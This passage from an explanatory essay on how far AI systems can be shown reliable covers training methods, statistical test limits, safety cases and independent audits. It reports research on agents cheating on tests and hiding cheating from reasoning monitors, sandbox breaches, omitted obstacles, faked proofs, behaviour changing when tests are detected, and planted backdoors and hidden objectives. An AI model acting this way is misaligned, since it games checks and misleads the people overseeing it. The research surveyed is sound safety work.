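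The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain the variation between models, but also cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking may therefore depend on the setting. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) describes an informal check in which Anthropic's coding agent worked 200 times on software containing an approved cheat. The agent never copied the cheat but also never removed it.

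All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use. But they show that testing a single agent can badly underestimate how much the same model will cheat in a team.

### Training on feedback and written principles

Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly by training it on feedback. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the main model over many rounds to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

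Written principles can replace some of the human judgments used to train a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and these comparisons replaced human choices in training. The method is cheaper than paying people to compare every pair, and the intended standard is written down, so outsiders can read and dispute it.

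Both methods make good behaviour more likely in situations like those in training, but neither can guarantee it elsewhere. Both also reward what the grader sees. A patient may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one, and a model trained on that patient's choices would learn to reassure. Penalising bad behaviour can similarly teach a model to hide it. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and detect cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

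The newest models show that training can make unsafe behaviour rarer. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and far less than Mythos 5 (39%), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

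A rate of 3.1% is still high for an agent that often meets such temptations. Over 50 independent scenarios, the chance of at least one violation would be about 79%. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model, so ordinary work should contain far fewer temptations. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so its behaviour in real use is harder to predict from these results.

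In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. A hospital might find such an agent better behaved but harder to rely on if it recommended a dose without mentioning that it could not open the latest blood test.

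### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to help a model handle hostile inputs. People or other models search for inputs that make the model misbehave, such as a dangerous request disguised as fiction. Developers add those inputs to the training data with the correct response, retrain the model and search again. Each round should make the remaining attacks harder to find, but developers can only expect the model to resist attacks similar to those already found.

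Better searching therefore matters a great deal, and much of it is now automatic. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests, and pays outsiders who find ways past them. It aimed to build an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of people in that programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the results of outsiders who attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns the classifiers around a model rather than the model itself. Automated search like this could also supply far more examples for adversarial training than human testers can.

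Adversarial training can also hide a flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Adversarial training could teach such a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' inputs and still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Good behaviour after adversarial training is therefore consistent with bad aims, although the experiment does not show how often training produces such flaws by accident, because the researchers planted this one.

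### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations, which might reveal bad aims even in a model that behaves well in every test. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms step by step into an answer. A probe is one of the simplest tools for reading activations. Researchers record activations in cases where some condition holds and cases where it does not, train a small classifier to tell the two apart, and apply it to new cases.

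Vaid used a probe on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see whether it represented cheating as permitted. The scale ran from 0 for agents working alone to 1 for agents told they could cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference is only suggestive. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so a probe for permission might be responding to something that tends to accompany it.

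Researchers once hoped for much more: a full account of how a model's parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this goal has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team has moved away from it towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change of its own in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

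Anthropic's team now expects interpretability to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, trace the causes of unwanted behaviour and help predict the effects of training. One promising tool translates activations into text, and Anthropic has trained Claude to do this for its own activations. Anthropic already monitors deployed models with systems built on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

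The work has become more urgent because models write out less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page describes that model as the company's most aligned, but Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model may therefore become more trustworthy while the evidence for relying on it gets weaker.

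### Proving that a system is safe

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee of any route to reliability. Engineers already use it on some software, stating a property mathematically and proving that the program has it for every possible input. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI systems. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

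For a dosing agent, the world model would predict how a patient's blood pressure and kidneys respond to each dose. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood pressure to stay below one in 10,000. A successful proof would cover patients nobody had tested and would hold regardless of the agent's aims.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to the world only as far as its symbols describe the world correctly, and that human bodies and societies are too complex to model precisely enough, with starting conditions that nobody can measure well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker versions, such as world models with explicit uncertainty and proofs that only set an upper limit on the probability of harm, and they expect AI to help with the work. AI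 has since become very good at mathematics, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. That should make proofs much easier to produce, but it does not provide the missing knowledge of how patients respond to drugs.

A system under pressure to produce proofs may also exploit gaps in the specification. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent changed the meaning of the symbols in an unproved conjecture, which made it trivially true without altering its text. The checker accepted the result, and other agents found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library and reused them.

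Proof is more practical for small parts of a system. A developer could prove that the rule system around a dosing agent never releases a dose above the clinical protocol's limit, whatever the model proposes. The proof would hold even for a hostile model, but it would not show that the limit was right for a particular patient or that a nurse had entered the patient's weight correctly.

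## How much evidence shows that a model is reliable

Engineers can prove properties of a small rule system inside a dosing agent, but most of the evidence about the rest of the agent has to come from tests. An agent can be reliable long before anyone can show that it is. Suppose one agent gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions and another once in 100,000. In a trial of 100 decisions, the worse agent has a 90% chance of giving no dangerous doses, and the better one has a 99.9% chance. The hospital would probably see the same result from both, even though one gives dangerous doses a hundred times as often.

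Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) treated building a dependable system and gaining confidence in it as separate problems. They argued that even if engineers built software dependable enough for the most critical uses, nobody would know that until it had been in use for a very long time.

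### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how much testing a claim requires. If an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

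*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million they need 3 million. An agent that doses 1,000 patients a day would make 30,000 decisions in a month, but would need more than eight years to make 3 million.

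Modest claims of reliability take few trials to support. A hospital that could tolerate a 3% failure rate would need only about 100 trials without a failure. If the vendor's promise to repay losses raised the tolerable rate to 15%, about 20 would be enough.

The rule gives the minimum number of trials because it assumes no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate of one in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials. A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and an agent ten times better has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build an agent that fails much less often than the claimed rate.

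### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with targets such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems on civil aircraft. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They assumed a constant failure rate and tests that resemble real use. For an observer who starts with no idea of the rate, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, is

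*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that ran for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, would therefore have only an even chance of lasting another billion. An observer who starts with a stronger belief that the system is reliable can reach the same confidence sooner, but most of that confidence then comes from the initial belief rather than the test.

A developer's past success does not justify a very strong starting belief either. If a method has worked in all *n* attempts so far, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight safe models in a row would therefore justify 90% confidence that the ninth is safe, but only if the ninth resembled the others.

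Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure and that failures are independent. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Engineers sometimes write several versions of a program separately and take a majority vote of their outputs, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

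The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, the figure given by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often. These figures assume that every mile carries the same risk and that the cars do not change during the test.

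Computing has since removed part of the obstacle. Butler and Finelli had already calculated that if a system handles one input a day in use, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test shrinks from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Few aircraft systems receive inputs that rarely, but a dosing agent makes decisions only occasionally for each patient, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that inexpensive simulation had made very long tests feasible. They argued that the main doubts then concern the simulated environment and the procedure for deciding whether each answer is right.

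Grading a dosing agent's decisions would be a serious difficulty. If a cardiologist took five minutes to check each dose, 3 million doses would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. An automatic grader would take far less labour. But if it missed half of the dangerous doses at random, the bound on the failure rate would double to 6/*n*. If it never recognised one kind of dangerous dose, no number of trials would reveal it.

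Engineers can also require less reliability from each component. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's design can give assessors a simple formula for what they can justifiably believe about it. The approach suits a complex agent paired with a simple checker that may be perfect. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions, and the hospital sees a 1% chance that the checker has any flaw. Even if a flawed checker let every dangerous dose through, the chance of one reaching a patient would be 1 in 100,000 per decision, provided that the hospital's doubts about the agent and the checker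 are unrelated. But the checker is perfect only if it stops every dangerous dose, and few rule systems could do that.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, says that testers can estimate the failure rate directly if they can draw plenty of cases from the intended use, but otherwise have to infer it from other evidence. When they have to infer it, they can no longer use the rule of three to judge how far to trust the answer. A hospital can sample its own past patients, but a frontier developer whose model will write software, give legal advice and run laboratory equipment has no such list of cases to draw from.

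Small differences between testing and use can greatly change how a model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when users asked. On direct questions, admission rates ranged from 8% to 92% across models. But the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A developer who tested one wording 30,000 times would know precisely how often the model admits to being AI when asked that way, but could still be wrong about how it responds to other wordings.

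The system also has to stay the same, and developers often update their models. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be a long run without failure after the repair. Retraining a model to fix one problem can change its behaviour on unrelated cases. If a vendor replaced its dosing agent every month, a hospital with 1,000 decisions a day could never use its own records to show that the current version's failure rate was below about one in 10,000. Records from earlier versions would help only to the extent that the versions behaved alike.

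Attackers also search for failures rather than meeting them by chance. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may find it in an afternoon. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could be bypassed. It also reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. For hostile use, the effort an attack takes is more informative than an average failure rate, although it reflects only the attackers who have tried so far.

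### Models that notice the test

Unlike a jet engine, an AI model may behave differently during an inspection, because models often recognise that they are probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by the research organisations MATS and Apollo Research in which models distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did. The models also overestimated how often they were being tested.

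Testers may also find it harder to tell what a model has noticed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, so people need to monitor both what agents do and how they reason. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

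When a model suspects it is being tested, the test misleads only if the model can tell the test from real use and acts on the difference. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including on real wards, would have no reason to behave differently in the two settings.

There is some evidence that models act on the belief that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed passages about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such passages. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The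 same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Tests can also make a model look less reliable than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance if the description was right and worsened it if the description was wrong. A tester therefore cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because some scores are already too low.

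Models also respond to who they think is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. With well-known AI figures, Claude was slightly less confident about its own behaviour (by 1.4 percentage points on average) and graded answers slightly more harshly (by about a tenth of a point out of ten). A few people produced much larger effects. With one Anthropic researcher, Claude's confidence fell by 5 percentage points and it was 7 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, but the models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Tests that use invented names could miss such behaviour.

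In the worst case, a test loses most of its value when the agent knows it is being tested. If a dosing agent recognises 90% of its test cases and takes special care with those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the agent recognised every test, the trials would provide no bound at all. The tester would not know how many tests the agent had recognised unless the tester could see it in the agent's reasoning.

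Testers disagree about the remedy. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), the mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that they need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that testers cannot anticipate new problems by sampling random interactions. Chiodo's proposal would give a hospital the representative cases that the rule of three requires, but the hospital would find each failure only after it had happened to a patient. The proposal therefore suits frequent, limited errors better than rare disasters.

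### Safety cases

No single test can show that a model is reliable, so developers and regulators in several industries set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing down each assumption in the argument lets critics challenge it.

A small safety case for the dosing agent might claim that fewer than one in 10,000 of its decisions at one hospital will produce a dangerous dose. The argument could have four steps.

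| Step | Evidence | How it could break |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave no dangerous dose in 30,000 test cases | Graded test records | The graders overlook one kind of dangerous dose |
| The test cases resemble the hospital's patients | Comparison of ages, kidney function and prescriptions | The hospital begins treating patients on dialysis |
| The hospital uses the version that the testers examined | Version records | The vendor updates the model |
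| The agent behaves on the ward as it did in the tests | Comparison of test logs and ward logs | The agent recognises tests |

The 30,000 trials support the claim only if all four steps hold. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that each assumption is true and including it in the calculation. Suppose the hospital has a 1% doubt about each step, the doubts do not overlap, and a broken step would raise the failure rate to one in 100. Taking one in 10,000 as the rate if every step holds, the expected failure rate is

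0.96 × 1/10,000 + 0.04 × 1/100 ≈ 5/10,000.

This is five times the rate in the claim, and four-fifths of it comes from the 4% chance that a step is wrong. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the expected rate only to about 4 in 10,000, while halving the chance of a wrong step would reduce it to 3 in 10,000. After a reasonable amount of testing, a developer can therefore gain more by checking the graders or comparing the logs than by running more tests.

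The method's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the 1%. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a low number, and the last step in the table is the hardest to quantify. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that some practitioners they respect reject such probabilities as an invitation to self-delusion. They replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that a calculation is useful if it shows that the grounds for confidence are limited.

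### A theorem about accuracy, trust and generality

More tests and better arguments can reduce these doubts, but some limits are mathematical. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They originally presented the result as a conflict between safety, trust and artificial general intelligence, but the newer terms fit their definitions better:

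- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human can prove the solution.

The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. In its simplest form, it concerns a system, A, that checks whether computer programs eventually stop and always finishes checking. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that uses A to check whether G itself stops. G runs forever if A outputs "yes" and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

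If A answered that G stops, it would be wrong, so an accurate A cannot give that answer. But when A does not give it, G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G stops. Because A cannot solve a problem that the people who trust it can solve, it does not reason at human level.

The same argument works if A has to judge whether a program will ever do something harmful, provided that A itself always finishes and does no harm. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version in which A gives probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25. In that version, some program stops with a probability of at least 99%, but A must decline to give an answer for it.

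The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on whether a hospital can rely on a dosing agent. Under the theorem's definition, a system that fails one specially built puzzle does not count as human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Declining to answer a puzzle about itself would not make the dosing agent more dangerous. A second system could solve the puzzle that defeats the first, although it would fail on a puzzle built for it.

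The comparison with humans is also uneven, because people prove that G stops by assuming, without proof, that A is accurate. If A is not accurate, their proof fails. Humans have similar blind spots, since nobody can truthfully answer yes to "Will you answer no to this question?" Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to show that human reasoning is superior in general. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives related limits on what AI systems can prove and describes them as similar to the limits humans face.

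In the theorem, trust is an assumption regardless of the evidence for it, whereas warranted reliance depends on evidence and can tolerate a known rate of error. The theorem rules out a perfect universal checker, one that would give the right verdict on every program, including programs built around the checker itself. It does not rule out a general system that fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, or prevent testers from finding good evidence that a system is that reliable.

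A related result applies more directly to models that help build their successors. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that people can check a general system at a fixed moment, but that no algorithm can extend the check to every change the system might make to itself. Using another general system as the supervisor does not help, because somebody would have to check the supervisor too. This is again a claim about all possible changes, and developers may still be able to prove that a particular change is harmless. Otherwise they can test every new version from the beginning, as long as each version stays in use longer than the tests take. If graders needed a month to judge 30,000 cases and the model changed every week, their results would always describe a version that was no longer in use.

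## Independent audits of AI developers

Much of the evidence about a frontier model stays inside the company that built it, including test records, version history and training data, and the company has commercial and security reasons to keep some of it private. An audit lets an outsider examine this evidence and report what conclusions it supports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, though they are frank about how much today's audits can miss.

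### From scope to follow-up

An audit starts with an agreement about what the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an accurate assessment of one product can mislead people about everything else the company does. A dosing vendor might show auditors the agent it sells while its own engineers use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. It might change the agent's instructions or tools after the audit, or combine several safe components into an unsafe system. If the vendor stores the model's parameters carelessly, a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards.

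The auditor then needs access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal computations, and grey-box access falls between the two. Auditors also need access to the developer's documents and employees. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

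Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that the developer cannot monitor, so that the developer cannot prepare its models for the auditor's tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried such an environment, though only on small systems outside commercial use. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

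In May 2026, for example, METR published a review of a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about use of the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

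METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development by itself in key fields. Readers needed the full review, not just the verdict, to learn that METR and Anthropic reached this conclusion for different reasons and that Anthropic's published reasons were weak.

METR released its original review of Anthropic's report together with an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the revised report raised new issues. It returned to the subject six months later. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this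 disagreement but had no power to block a release.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems |
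| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; computing records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
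| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections of buildings at short notice | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors repeat some of the developer's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare written policies with what the staff do. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits would run continuously and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues stress that all these figures are very uncertain.

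In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought that, with large investments, the necessary methods might be ready in early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. AAL-4 would suit uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

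The levels available now are therefore much better at catching carelessness than fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AAL-2 audit passes 90% of sound vendors, 20% of careless ones and 80% of dishonest ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a vendor is sound rather than careless by 4.5. It multiplies the odds that the vendor is sound rather than dishonest by only about 1.1, so a hospital that suspected its vendor of lying would learn almost nothing from the pass.

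### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to misreport. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in collaboration with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting plants there had to hire and pay private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

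The audit system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

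The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
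- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Repeat measurements at a sample of the other plants showed that auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of their figures fell just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

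The audits reduced pollution as well as making reports of it more accurate. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment could not separate the effects of each. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat measurements alone would leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that hired them. Checking one reading in five can still be a strong deterrent. If the engineers chose each reading independently, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

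An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the random assignment and central payment of auditors. Repeat checks would be harder to copy, because two teams of AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about what a test shows, whereas two engineers measuring pollution with the same equipment should get similar readings. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. Without those penalties, the auditors' reports might have had much less effect on the plants.

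### The search for a hidden objective

Honest auditors can still fail if they see too little. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a bad aim that researchers had deliberately given a model. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited the rest, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a list of habits.

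Four teams had up to three days to investigate a model whose hidden objective they did not know. Three of them had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, got the model to behave in revealing ways, and used an interpretability tool that breaks activations into more readable parts. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the objective.

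This result supports the case for going beyond AAL-1, but it comes from only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. The training data also contained documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit. If a model developed a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. Deeper access should still help with evaluation awareness, because training records are the same whether or not a model recognises a test.

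### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), compares the evaluators to supervisors who work alongside bank employees. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

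Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its publications. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to staff.

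METR's access at Anthropic probably goes deeper than AAL-2 requires but falls short of AAL-3, under which several auditors could examine any process they chose and a separate body would receive their unredacted reports. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

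### Three dismissals at OpenAI

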